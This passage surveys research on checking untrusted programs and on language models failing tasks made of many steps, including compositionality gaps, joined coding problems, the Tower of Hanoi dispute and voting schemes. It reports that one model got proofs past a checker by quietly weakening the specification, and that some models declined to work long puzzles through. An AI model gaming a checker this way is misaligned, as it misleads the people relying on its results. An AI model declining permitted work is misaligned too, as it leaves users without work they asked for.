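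If the program answers "no", there is no relabelling to find, so the checker tests the program another way. It secretly picks one of the two networks at random, scrambles the labels, and asks the program whether the scrambled copy is isomorphic to the first network. If the networks are different, a correct program will answer "yes" exactly when the copy came from the first. If they are the same, scrambled copies of the two are indistinguishable, so the program can match the secret choice only by luck and would pass 20 rounds about once in a million times.

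Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld extended the idea from single answers to a program's overall error rate. Mori and Itoh explain that a self-tester passes a program that is wrong on few enough inputs and fails one that is wrong on too many. For example, a program might be meant to multiply whole numbers from 0 to 999 by 7 and keep the last three digits. The tester picks two inputs at random and checks that the program's answers for them add up to its answer for their sum, keeping only the last three digits of each sum. This check doesn't require any of the correct answers.

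A program that multiplies by 8 or one that always returns zero would also pass this test. Their answers are consistent with each other but wrong, as coherent forecasts can be. The tester must therefore also check that adding 1 to an input adds 7 to the output.

The same relationship can repair a program that is mostly right. To get the answer for an input x, a self-corrector chooses a random number r and adds the program's answers for r and x − r. Both r and x − r are random inputs, so if the program is wrong on 1% of inputs, the sum is wrong at most 2% of the time. This works even if the program always fails on x. But Mori and Itoh show that, under a standard assumption in cryptography, some problems have a checker but no self-corrector.

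### False "no" answers on satisfiability

The sources that define satisfiability don't include a blind test of this sort. The rota procedure also can't detect a program that answers "no" to everything, because the user has nothing to build if the first answer is "no".

A false "no" further down can also go unnoticed. If the program had wrongly answered that A couldn't be false, the user would have put Ann on the rota and ended up with Ann and Cal, which also satisfies all three rules.

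The solution is a short proof of a "yes" answer, but a "no" answer may have no short proof. Czerner, Esparza and colleagues (2024), in *A Resolution-Based Interactive Proof System for UNSAT*, note that proofs of unsatisfiability can grow exponentially with the size of the formula, unless a widely held conjecture is false. The largest proofs at recent competitions for satisfiability programs were approaching a terabyte.

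A user can verify a "no" by questioning a program instead of reading a long proof. *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) describes how a powerful but untrusted program can convince a user that a formula has exactly zero solutions. However, that program has to be able to count solutions, which seems to be much harder than telling whether there are any. The blog post *Is Satisfiability Checkable?* (2004) identifies this as the obstacle to a checker for satisfiability, because the checker can only question a program that answers yes or no, and the known methods all seem to need counting. Some problems that are probably much harder than satisfiability do have checkers, because a program that could solve them could also count.

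Mahmoody and Xiao (2009), in *On the Power of Randomized Reductions and the Checkability of SAT*, wrote that whether SAT has a checker had been an open question for twenty years, with no widely held belief either way. If every problem whose solutions are quick to check were also quick to solve (P = NP), a checker could ignore the program and solve the formula itself. A proof that no checker exists would therefore prove that P ≠ NP. Eisele notes that P versus NP was still open in December 2026, so nobody has ruled out a checker.

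A second program makes checking much easier. Suppose two programs disagree about a formula, and the user knows that one of them is correct on every input. The user can run the rota procedure on the one that answered "yes". If it leads to a solution, the formula is satisfiable, and if it doesn't, the other program was right. *Identifying an Honest EXP^NP Oracle Among Many* (2015) shows that a user can choose between rival programs in this way even for some problems that almost certainly have no checker. The method depends on one of the programs being reliable, because if both wrongly answer "no", the user learns nothing.

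### Work that has no exact reduction

Most jobs outside mathematics have nothing like these procedures. The closest equivalent at the hospital might be an expert who can always tell whether a half-finished request could still win the insurer's approval. If every box on the form had a short list of options, a clerk could complete the form one box at a time by asking the expert about each option, and a rejection would show that the expert had been wrong. But the insurer might treat identical requests differently, and some boxes require a written explanation that no list of options could cover.

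The ten stages the agent's supplier advertises are even further from an exact reduction, so the only way to find out how much performance the agent loses when it combines them is to run the experiment.

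## Experiments that ask the same questions alone and joined

In the basic experiment, a researcher asks a model two questions separately, then asks a single question that needs both answers, and compares the scores. But joining the questions usually changes other things too. The prompt gets longer, the model may have to work out what the parts are, and a mistake in one step can cause a mistake in the next. The more of these things change at once, the harder it is to tell why a model fails.

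### Two-step questions

The best-known early experiment of this kind is in *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models*, by Press and colleagues (2022). They asked OpenAI's GPT-3 models questions such as the calling code of the painter Frida Kahlo's birthplace. The models often answered both parts correctly when asked separately but got the combined question wrong. The compositionality gap is the share of combined questions a model gets wrong, out of those where it gets both parts right. It was about 40% and didn't shrink in larger models, which improved faster on single facts than on combinations of them.

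Later papers use the name for other quantities, so their figures aren't always comparable. Suppose a model gets both parts right on 80 questions out of 100, and gets 50 of the joined questions right, including five where it missed a part. It then got 35 joined questions wrong despite getting both parts right, so the gap by the original definition is 35 out of 80, or about 44%. Another definition subtracts the 50 from the 80, which makes the gap 30 percentage points.

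Hosseini, Sordoni and colleagues (2024), in *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal*, used the product rule instead. They chained school maths problems into 1,200 pairs, using the answer to the first problem as a number in the second. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored only 1.1 points below what the product rule predicted. The cheaper GPT-4o mini scored 14.2 points below its prediction, though it did nearly as well as GPT-4o on single problems, and Google's small Gemma2 9B scored 37.3 points below its own.

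With only two parts, a large shortfall is a contradiction even if the errors aren't independent, because the product rule exceeds the Fréchet bound by only the product of the two failure rates. If a model gets each problem right 90% of the time, the product rule predicts 81% and the bound is 80%. GPT-4o mini got more than 90% of the single problems right, so scoring 14.2 points below the product rule also puts it well below the bound.

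Leaked test questions don't seem to explain why models did worse on paired problems. When Hosseini and colleagues changed a number in each problem, which should have hurt a model that had memorized the answers, most of the models did about as well as before. Some models did worse on the first problem because another one followed it, and many did worse on the second problem even after getting the first one right. Extra training on single problems didn't always help with pairs. When the researchers trained Gemma2 27B on single problems for long enough, its score on them kept rising while its score on pairs fell.

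Newer models show little or no gap on the older two-step tests. *AgentCoMa* (Alazraki, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 of them on MultiArith, which has two-step sums, and Bamboogle, a set of two-fact questions by Press and colleagues. On MultiArith, the average gap was less than one point. On Bamboogle, the models got both parts right 53% of the time and the joined question right 52% of the time. In more than 80% of their Bamboogle failures, they had also missed at least one part, so the usual problem was a missing fact.

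### Commonsense and arithmetic

AgentCoMa is a harder test, though each of its steps is easy. In one example, a garage contains a power drill, six hammers, three extension cords, a leaf blower and seven screwdrivers, and all the electrical items have to go in a weatherproof cabinet. The full task is to work out how many items go in the cabinet. The commonsense part is to identify the electrical items. In the arithmetic part, the electrical items are already named, and the task is only to find the total, which is five.

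Alazraki and colleagues gave 180 questions like this to 61 open-weight models. The median model answered more than 85% of each kind of part correctly, and got both parts right in nearly 75% of cases, but it answered only 42% of the joined questions correctly. A model that gets exactly 85% on each part must get both right at least 70% of the time (the Fréchet bound), so 42% is far too low to be explained by how errors on the two parts overlap.

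The medians might come from different models, so checking each model separately is safer. The bound in the table is the sum of the two part scores minus 100.

| | Commonsense alone | Arithmetic alone | Fréchet bound | Joined question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.9% | 96.1% | 90.0% | 73.3% |
| SimpleRL 32B | 95.6% | 97.8% | 93.4% | 66.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81.1% | 83.9% | 65.0% | 33.3% |
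| SimpleRL 1.5B | 45.0% | 59.4% | 4.4% | 12.8% |
| People | 84.4% | 89.4% | 73.8% | 82.8% |

By this calculation, 58 of the 61 models fall below the bound. The three exceptions are very small models that do so badly on the parts that almost any result on the whole would be consistent with their scores. People show no significant gap, but the human result is an average over 45 crowd workers, none of whom saw both a question and its parts.

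So nearly all of these models either do the parts less well than this within the joined question, or can't put the parts together, or both. Alazraki and colleagues think that models treat the joined question as pure arithmetic because they have seldom seen the two kinds of reasoning mixed in their training data.

They also tested a simpler explanation, that the joined question is longer than the commonsense part. They added the numbers from the joined question to the commonsense part, which doesn't need them. Llama 3.1 8B's score on that part fell from 81.1% to 62.8%. Even with this lower score, the bound would be 46.7%, well above the 33.3% the model scored on the joined questions. For all 16 models tested on the longer version, the bound is still above the score on the joined questions.

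The evidence for the paper's own explanation is less convincing. A statistical test of how familiar a text is to a model did find the joined questions less familiar than the parts. The paper also looks for the neurons that matter most to each kind of question. In Llama 3.1 8B, the neurons for the joined questions overlapped by 39% with those for arithmetic and by only 3% with those for commonsense. But the method selects neurons that contribute to the correct answer, and a joined question has the same correct answer as its arithmetic part and almost the same wording. A large overlap with the arithmetic neurons is therefore likely even in a model that uses its commonsense well.

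It's also unclear whether stronger models have the problem. In a preliminary test on 60 questions, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 got 84% on each part and 68% on the joined questions, which is exactly the Fréchet bound. OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini each scored four points below their bounds, a difference of two or three questions, but Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash fell 15 points below its bound. All of these models are old now, and Alazraki and colleagues tested none from 2026.

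### Supplying the answers to some steps

A researcher can try to find where a model goes wrong by doing some of the steps for it. An, Kadhe and colleagues (2026) did this with six small models in *STaD*. In one of their problems, the model has to work out how much a woman earns each day by selling eggs. It must add up the eggs she uses, subtract that total from the number laid, and multiply the remainder by the price. If the model still fails when given the first result in the prompt, but succeeds when also given the second, the trouble seems to be with the subtraction.

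Supplying a result helps a model that can't subtract just as much as one that can subtract but doesn't realize it should, so the improvement doesn't show which problem the model had. An and colleagues conclude that models often have a skill and fail to use it in context. But in one of their examples, arithmetic on lengths of time, the models got only 42% to 71% right when tested on the arithmetic alone. Their failures on the whole task could therefore come from weak arithmetic rather than from trouble joining the parts.

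Another approach is to have the model do every part and a program join them. Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Self-Improvement*, asked a model for the separate commands in a computing task, such as sorting a list and keeping the first five lines, and connected them with the standard symbol for passing one command's output to the next. On program-writing and question-answering tasks, answers built from the parts were more accurate than the model's direct answers to the whole. When the assembled answer is right and the direct answer is wrong, the model evidently has the skills for the parts and probably failed at joining them.

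This only works if the program joins the parts correctly. In an addition task, Shin and colleagues split long numbers into blocks, had the model add each block, and wrote the results side by side. For 1160 + 2245, the model correctly adds the blocks to get 11 + 22 = 33 and 60 + 45 = 105, but writing these side by side gives 33105 instead of 3405. The error comes from the joining rule, which doesn't carry the 1, and not from the model.

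### Joined coding problems

Fang, He and colleagues (2026), in *CodeWalk*, join existing programming problems automatically, which lets them vary the number of parts. They use four kinds of task:

- **Bug repair.** The model has to fix several bugs, each of which shares a file with at least one of the others.
- **Proof completion.** The model has to supply the missing annotations that let a proof checker verify a chain of functions.
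- **Complexity analysis.** The model has to choose one of seven labels for how a program's running time grows with its input.
- **Clone equivalence.** The model has to judge whether two programs, each made of a chain of smaller ones, always behave the same way.

Fang and colleagues report that accuracy falls faster than it would if failures were independent. As a check on this, the table shows the accuracy expected under independence for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol and the Chinese model Kimi-K3, which is each model's score on single problems raised to the power of three or ten.

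| Task and model | One part | Three parts: product rule | Three parts: actual | Ten parts: product rule | Ten parts: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug repair, GPT-5.6-Sol | 100% | 100% | 78.6% | – | – |
| Bug repair, Kimi-K3 | 82.0% | 55.1% | 43.5% | – | – |
| Proofs, GPT-5.6-Sol | 94.0% | 83.1% | 35.0% | 53.9% | 0% |
| Proofs, Kimi-K3 | 87.9% | 67.9% | 57.9% | 27.5% | 0% |
| Complexity, GPT-5.6-Sol | 68.8% | 32.6% | 57.5% | 2.4% | 35.0% |
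| Complexity, Kimi-K3 | 63.8% | 26.0% | 48.8% | 1.1% | 38.8% |
| Equivalence, GPT-5.6-Sol | 98.8% | 96.4% | 89.3% | 88.6% | 72.3% |
| Equivalence, Kimi-K3 | 95.3% | 86.6% | 90.5% | 61.8% | 73.3% |

The report is right about bug repair and proofs, where the decline is steeper than the product rule predicts. In complexity analysis the decline is much gentler, and in clone equivalence it depends on the model.

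The product rule fits complexity analysis poorly because it assumes that the whole succeeds only if every part does. Here the model gives one label for the entire program, and it can get that label right by guessing or despite misjudging one function.

Clone equivalence mixes two tasks. If the programs differ, the model only has to find one difference, and both models stayed close to perfect at that however long the chain was. If the programs are equivalent, the model has to judge every pair of methods correctly, so the product rule applies. Both models were right about more than 97% of single equivalent pairs, which predicts at least 74% for chains of ten. They got 46% and 51%, because they increasingly reported differences that weren't there. Once we separate the two kinds of question, accuracy here also falls faster than the product rule predicts.

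Bug repair shows the clearest contradiction between results on the parts and results on the whole. GPT-5.6-Sol fixed all 200 bugs when given them one at a time, so its failures on groups of bugs can't be due to a bug it couldn't fix alone. Fang and colleagues suggest two possible causes. Fixes to the same file can interfere with each other, and the model gets one combined list of failing tests but not the number of bugs. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of these two causes.

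The long proofs also show why answers to the whole task need careful grading. On 19 of the 100 ten-part tasks, GPT-5.6-Sol produced something that the proof checker accepted, but each time it had left out required pieces of the specification and so had proved something easier. Grading by the proof checker alone would have given a success rate of 19% instead of zero.

### Unrelated questions in one prompt

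If the questions are unrelated, the model has no results to carry from one to the next and no hidden steps to discover. It only has to answer each question.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws*, paired up 500 maths questions from different subjects. They argue that an ideal model's reasoning on a pair would be as long as its reasoning on the two questions separately, added together, and that its success rate on the pair would be the product of its success rates on each question. None of the 11 models they tested came close to either prediction. Reasoning length differed from the prediction by an average of between 32% and 53% of the average predicted length.

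The results on accuracy are harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues estimated each success rate from only eight attempts, so a model that followed the product rule exactly would still appear to violate it on many pairs. The measure also ignores direction, so it would count a model that did better than predicted as a failure.

Their training experiment is more informative. They collected correct solutions to single questions and to pairs, and selected those where the length of the pair's solution was closest to the combined length of the two single solutions. Four small models trained on these solutions gained between 1.2 and 3.1 points more on six maths benchmarks, mostly made up of single questions, than the same models gained from training on randomly picked correct solutions. This suggests that how a model allocates its reasoning affects how many problems it can solve.

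The experiment in *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition* (Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues, 2026) isolates the cause better than any of the others. For each model, the researchers kept only the questions it solved in all three attempts when each question was asked alone. They then put 3, 6, 10 or 20 of these questions in a single prompt, with the wording unchanged, and graded every answer separately.

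Choosing questions this way could create a false drop in accuracy. A model that solves a question 80% of the time will pass the three-attempt test about half the time, and will then seem to get worse if it misses that question later. To avoid this, Li and colleagues measured each model's accuracy on the single questions again in new runs, and used that as the baseline for the grouped questions.

The accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 still fell by about seven points when it answered ten graduate-level science questions at once. That loss applies to each question, so a model that would otherwise get every question right would have only a 48% chance of getting all ten right, assuming its errors are independent.

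The models weren't running out of room. In most of the datasets, fewer than 1% of the responses reached the length limit. What changed was how much the models reasoned about each question. Li and colleagues had the models name each question as they turned to it, so that they could count the tokens spent on each one. For seven open-weight models, they found that

reasoning on a question in a group of k ≈ reasoning on the same question alone × k^m,

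where m is a negative number that depends on the model and the dataset. Its median was −0.54. With ten questions, each one then gets about 29% of the reasoning that it would get alone, and all ten together get less than three times as much as a single question.

The models cut their reasoning by roughly the same proportion on easy and hard questions. They had been reasoning about the easy questions for longer than necessary, so the failures were mostly on questions that needed long reasoning. On two sets of questions that need very little reasoning, performance did not generally fall, and several models improved.

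The cut in reasoning might still be a side effect of something else about the crowded prompt. To test this, Li and colleagues gave the models single questions again, but stopped their reasoning at about the length it had reached in the group. Accuracy fell again, and still fell most on the questions that needed long reasoning. It fell further than in the groups, probably because stopping a model partway through its reasoning does more harm than letting it plan a shorter answer. This shows that shorter reasoning is enough to cause a loss like the one in the groups, though it doesn't prove that shorter reasoning explains all of that loss.

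Li and colleagues didn't count the reasoning tokens that Claude Opus 5 used on each question, so the explanation is only an inference for that model. On the full set of science questions, including those it sometimes gets wrong alone, Claude's score fell by only 0.9 points when the questions were joined in random groups of six. Qwen3.8 27B, the newest of the open-weight models, had a median exponent of only −0.15, which means that each question in a group of ten gets about 71% of its usual reasoning. The amount of reasoning also isn't all that matters. Three versions of OLMo 3, from successive stages of its training, cut their reasoning by similar amounts, but the final version lost much less accuracy than the other two.

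A small version of DeepSeek-R1 correctly answered 81.5% of a set of simple factual questions when they were asked alone, but only 28.6% when they were asked in groups of six. The drop came mainly from formatting rather than reasoning. The model often didn't follow the required answer format, so the grading program couldn't read its answers.

Apart from cases like that, the models had the skill that their scores on single questions suggested, but they applied less effort when there was more to do. The agents that analysed fruit flies for Horstmann and colleagues similarly trained their models for less time in the full analysis. If a hospital's agent fails for this reason, improving it at each stage may not help much, but it might be enough to run the most demanding stages separately. Li and colleagues also recommend separating an agent's difficult steps, by handing them to a second agent that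 starts with an empty prompt.

To save tokens, Li and colleagues measured which questions a model answered less accurately in groups, asked those alone or in small groups, and put the rest in large ones. Averaged over seven of their eight datasets, this used 43% fewer tokens than asking every question alone, with no loss of accuracy. The questions that need small groups differ from model to model, so the measurements for one model are of little use for another.

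A limit on answer length can also cut a model's reasoning short, and this may have affected AgentCoMa, which limited answers to 2,048 tokens. AgentCoMa included the same version of DeepSeek-R1 that Li and colleagues tested. With a much higher limit, they found that it used about 2,400 tokens on an average school maths problem, so some of its failures on AgentCoMa's joined questions may be unfinished answers. This is less likely for models such as Llama 3.3 70B, which don't reason at length before answering.

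### Right on the whole, wrong on a part

A model may also get the whole right but fail a part that the whole supposedly requires. In that case, either the model completed the whole without that part or the test of the part is faulty.

Suppose a question asks when the director of a certain film was born, and comes with two articles that contain only one date of birth. A program can answer correctly by giving that date, without finding out who directed the film. Tang and colleagues (2020) tested for this in *Do Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems Know How to Answer the Single-Hop Sub-Questions?* and found that leading systems often answered a multi-step question correctly but failed on one of its steps. A high score on the whole questions was therefore poor evidence that the systems were reasoning through the steps.

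Yang and colleagues (2024) made a similar comparison in *Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems if They Can Solve Harder Ones?* They wrote pairs of questions in which one is strictly harder than the other. GPT-4, the most consistent model they tested, solved the easier question in 92.2% of the cases where it solved the harder one. They attribute some of its failures on easier questions to misreading or being distracted by irrelevant details, which are ordinary mistakes and don't suggest a shortcut.

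More recent cases are less clear. Zhang and colleagues show DeepSeek-R1 getting 50% on a question that requires finding a sum and then squaring it, but only 38% on a question about squaring alone. It also reasoned longer about the second, easier question. If the model attempted each question eight times, as in the paper's main experiments, the difference in accuracy is a single attempt.

In the results from Alazraki and colleagues, models also sometimes missed a part of a question but still got the whole right. On Bamboogle, Llama 3.3 70B got both parts right on 67.2% of the 125 questions but got 71.2% of the joined questions right, so this must have happened on at least five questions. The averages for the ten larger models imply that it also happened on roughly 5% of AgentCoMa questions. But another language model graded AgentCoMa's commonsense parts and disagreed with a human expert about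 6% of the time, so many of these cases could be grading errors.

An and colleagues report the largest reversal. Granite 2B, a small model from IBM, solved 83% of a set of school maths problems with about four steps each. When it attempted the steps separately, it scored no higher than 75% on any of the ten most common skills, and only 11% on extracting the numbers from the text. These results are very hard to reconcile if the problems require those steps and the separate tests measure them fairly. A model could hardly solve so many word problems without being able to find the numbers in them. More likely, the steps were harder to understand outside their original problems, or the grader accepted only one form of answer.

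## Long tasks made of easy steps

A test of single steps can easily miss an error rate that ruins a long task. If an agent gets each step right 99.9% of the time, a tester who tries 100 steps will probably see no errors. But if the task has 5,000 steps and any mistake spoils it, the agent has less than a 1% chance of completing it, by the product rule. So failure on a very long task is weak evidence against a claim that the agent is skilled at the steps, unless the claim is precise enough to rule out such small error rates.

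### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

In June 2025, researchers at Apple drew a much stronger conclusion from failures on long tasks. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer. They used four puzzles that they could make bigger without changing the rules:

- **Tower of Hanoi.** The model has to move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a spare peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the work.
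- **Checker Jumping.** Red and blue checkers have to swap ends along a line that has one empty space.
- **River Crossing.** Actors and their theatrical agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is there too.
- **Blocks World.** The model has to rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

On every puzzle, accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain size. In the Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks, which take 31 moves, but the models began to fail at seven or eight disks, which take 127 or 255. As puzzles approached the size at which accuracy collapsed, the models also wrote less reasoning, although they were well under their output limit. Putting the solution method in the prompt made no difference. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental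 barriers to generalizable reasoning."

The most widely shared reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), most of which Lawsen wrote with Claude. It points out that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs in a boat that holds three, so the models had scored zero on puzzles that can't be solved. It also estimates that each Hanoi move takes about ten tokens to write, so a 64,000-token answer can fit the moves for only 12 or 13 disks. When Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks, they nearly always got it right, though he ran only a few trials.

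According to the technology news site The Decoder, Lawsen later called the reply a joke filled with errors. The original Apple paper did include impossible puzzles, though, and the revised version leaves them out, along with Hanoi puzzles of more than 12 disks. The point about output limits was weaker, because the reply itself notes that most models failed before nine disks, well inside the limit, and suggests that they stopped before they had to.

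Some evidence supports that. When the AI researcher Lawrence Chan (2025) repeated the Hanoi test in *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that nine or more disks needed too many tokens to do by hand. It then gave the correct method and a wrong list of moves that it hadn't worked through. Claude Opus 4 often refused to try. Avoiding the work because it is too long is a more ordinary explanation for the drop in reasoning than a fundamental barrier, and it resembles the shrinking effort that Li and colleagues found when they put many questions in one prompt. Chan adds that he couldn't write out 1,023 moves without a mistake either, and would write a program instead.

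But the models also failed when they did try. Shojaee and colleagues reply in their revised paper that the first wrong move usually came at around move 40 with eight disks, and within about the first 100 moves with ten. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) removed the need for a long answer. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for a fixed number of moves at a time, starting each prompt from the position where the previous answer ended. The model still failed consistently with about eight or more disks.

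Their River Crossing results were completely different and show that length alone is a poor guide to difficulty. When given only solvable puzzles, Gemini reliably handled those with 100 pairs and a four-person boat, which can take 200 moves. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a three-person boat, where few solutions exist.

A sudden collapse at eight disks can also happen without any drop in a model's skill at each move. If a model got each move right 99% of the time, independently, it would solve the puzzle 73% of the time with five disks, 28% with seven, 8% with eight and less than 1% with nine, because each new disk roughly squares the success rate.

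The real decline was steeper than this. If errors came at a steady rate and the first usually appeared around move 40, Claude should have failed about half of the 31-move puzzles, but it solved nearly all of them. So it must have made more mistakes per move in the larger puzzles, perhaps because the positions were harder to keep track of or it put less effort into each move.

The Hanoi result still shows that the reasoning models of mid-2025 couldn't reliably write out a few hundred moves by hand, even when they had the method. Chan accepts that this may be a real limit on carrying out a procedure, which is a much narrower ability than reasoning. The programs don't prove that the models can reason, either. Shojaee and colleagues reply that standard solutions to these puzzles are probably in the training data, so a model could be reciting one. Their evidence also includes failures on River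 Crossing with three pairs, which length can't explain because the puzzle takes only 11 moves. However, Gemini solved puzzles of that size easily, so the size was hardly a barrier for reasoning models in general.

### When the model already has the plan

If the trouble lies in carrying out a procedure, it should also appear in a task that requires no planning. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) tests models on such a task. Each model was given a dictionary that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of common five-letter words. On each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added that number to a running total. It needed no knowledge beyond the dictionary and no plan of its own, because the words it received determined which numbers to add.

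Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. But when they had to answer without writing out any reasoning, even the best, Qwen3 32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake.

Larger models lasted much longer than smaller ones, even where both were close to perfect on a single turn. Sinha and colleagues explain why with a formula. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently, and never corrects a mistake, the number of steps at which its success rate falls to s is

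H = ln(s) ÷ ln(p).

A model that is 99% accurate at each step can complete a task of about 69 steps with a 50% success rate, and one that is 99.9% accurate can complete about 693 steps at the same rate. The second model would score less than one point higher on a short test, even though it can handle tasks ten times as long.

The formula assumes that accuracy stays the same from one step to the next, but in these experiments it fell. The growing length of the conversation may have caused the drop, or the model's earlier mistakes may have led it to make more. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong, and measured its accuracy on turn 100. Even when all the earlier answers were correct, the smaller models did worse than they had at the start, so length matters. The more mistakes the researchers planted, the worse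 the models did. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 were close to perfect after 100 correct turns, but planted mistakes still lowered their accuracy.

Sinha and colleagues think this happens because language models learn to continue a text in the way it has been going. Reasoning versions of Qwen3 didn't have the problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. For the other models, deleting the earlier turns from the conversation helped, while telling them to check their answers didn't fully fix the problem.

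However, this effect can't explain why Qwen3 32B so rarely got through 15 turns without a mistake. Before a model's first error, there are no earlier errors to influence it, and after the first error the run has already failed. The chance of a perfect run therefore depends only on the model's accuracy when every earlier turn was correct. The effect does matter when mistakes can be repaired, because one mistake makes the next more likely. It can also mislead a tester who averages accuracy on turn 100 over all runs. Many of those runs already contain mistakes, so the average will be lower than the model's accuracy after a perfect history.

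Reasoning also greatly increased the number of steps a model could do in a single reply. Without it, DeepSeek-V3 couldn't add up more than six numbers with 80% accuracy. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, could add more than 100. Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176. By the formula, those last two figures correspond to about 99.95% and 99.99% accuracy at each step. Telling such rates apart with much confidence would take tens of thousands of single-step tests.

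### A million moves without an error

Five months after the Apple paper, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) reported a perfect solution to the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Their system, MAKER, used GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap model that doesn't reason at length before it answers.

MAKER gives each move to a fresh copy of the model. The prompt contains a strategy for the puzzle, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and the model replies with the next move and the resulting position. MAKER collects several replies and accepts the first answer to lead every other by three votes. It discards replies that are badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, since those are signs of confused reasoning.

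If the model gives the right answer with probability p and there is only one rival answer, the right one wins a vote with a required lead of k with probability

1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − p) ÷ p)^k).

Suppose the model is wrong once in 1,000 moves, roughly the rate Meyerson and colleagues found for replies of normal length. Without voting, it has practically no chance of making a million correct moves in a row. With a required lead of three, it is wrong about once in a billion moves, and its chance of a perfect solution is about 99.9%. Even a model that was wrong once in 100 moves would have about a 99% chance with a required lead of four.

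This works only if the voting happens often enough. Sinha and colleagues found that majority voting hardly increased the number of steps that models could complete in a single reply. Two attempts at a single move usually agree in every detail, which seldom happens with long chains of steps. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the cost of a reliable solution grows exponentially with the number of moves assigned to each copy of the model.

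MAKER succeeded without making the model any better at single moves. GPT-4.1 mini was already good at them, and failing at a million moves on its own would not have shown otherwise. Likewise, the earlier failures of Claude and Gemini don't show that they were bad at single moves. MAKER can't show that they were good at them either, because it used a different model and took over most of the work of joining the moves together. Splitting up the puzzle wasn't enough by itself. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues had also split it up, but they had no vote to catch a wrong move, so a single mistake still ended the attempt.

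Voting fails on any step where a wrong answer is the model's most likely one, because more votes then make the mistake more certain. The formula also assumes that all moves are equally hard, but they weren't. The first two votes were both wrong on more moves than expected by chance, and one move took 18 rounds to settle. Discarding suspicious replies made these double errors less common.

A bigger limitation is that someone has to know how to divide the task. The Tower of Hanoi has a known strategy that determines every move, so a program can compare answers exactly. Hospital paperwork has no such strategy, and two good letters to an insurer will rarely match word for word. Meyerson and colleagues suggest having a language model judge whether two answers mean the same thing, but the model would make mistakes too.

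### Keeping work that has passed a check

Voting is one way to check a result before building on it. Liu and colleagues analyse checks in general. In their procedure, an agent retries a step until a result passes the check, keeps that result and moves on, and gives up if it runs out of attempts. If every step succeeds only when the accepted result is correct, the chance of completing all N steps correctly is at least

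[(1 − ρ^R) × (1 − α)]^N.

Here ρ is the highest chance that the check rejects a result, R is the number of attempts allowed at each step, and α is the highest share of accepted results that are wrong. All three apply to steps that the agent reaches without an earlier mistake.

In the 100-step example, the agent may make up to 1,200 attempts but will need fewer than 200 on average. If it had to restart the job after every rejection, it would need 100 acceptances in a row. With a check that rejects half of all results, that would happen about once in 10^30 tries.

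Extra attempts can't reduce α, so to guarantee a success rate of 1 − δ, the check has to satisfy

α < 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/N).

For a 95% success rate over 100 steps, no more than about one accepted result in 1,950 can be wrong. The limit is one in 19,500 over 1,000 steps and about one in 20 million over MAKER's million moves. With an error rate of one in a billion, MAKER's vote would easily meet that last limit.

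A stricter check can reduce α, but it may also reject more good work. If a result must pass several imperfect checks, passing can become so rare that the retries take more work than the checks save. Liu and colleagues find that requiring a result to pass only a majority of the checks can take much less work, provided good results pass the checks more often than bad ones. These are worst-case guarantees, so an agent that can notice and repair an accepted mistake may do better. When a checked agent fails a long job, the check may be the cause, even if the agent is as good at each step as its makers say.

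### METR's task lengths and Ord's half-life

Real tasks don't usually divide into equal steps, so the research organisation METR measures their length by how long people take to do them. For a 2025 study, it assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, cybersecurity and machine learning, and estimated the task length at which each AI agent succeeds half the time. This length was 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and for the best agents it had been doubling about every seven months.

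In an essay for the research group Forethought, *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation for the way success falls with length. Perhaps an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of the task, measured in human working time. If it succeeds half the time on tasks of length T, its success rate on tasks of length t is then

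0.5^(t ÷ T).

This is the rule for radioactive decay, with T as the half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work. It succeeds 80% of the time on tasks about 0.32 T long, and 99% of the time on tasks about T/69 long. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that means 19 minutes for 80% and 51 seconds for 99%. METR's estimate for 80% was 15 minutes, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data.

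Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many smaller ones, that failing any of them spoils the whole, and that agents are poor at recovering from mistakes. People did better on long tasks than a constant failure rate predicts. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which would imply a success rate of about 0.4% at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting their mistakes, or that the data may simply mix people of different ability.

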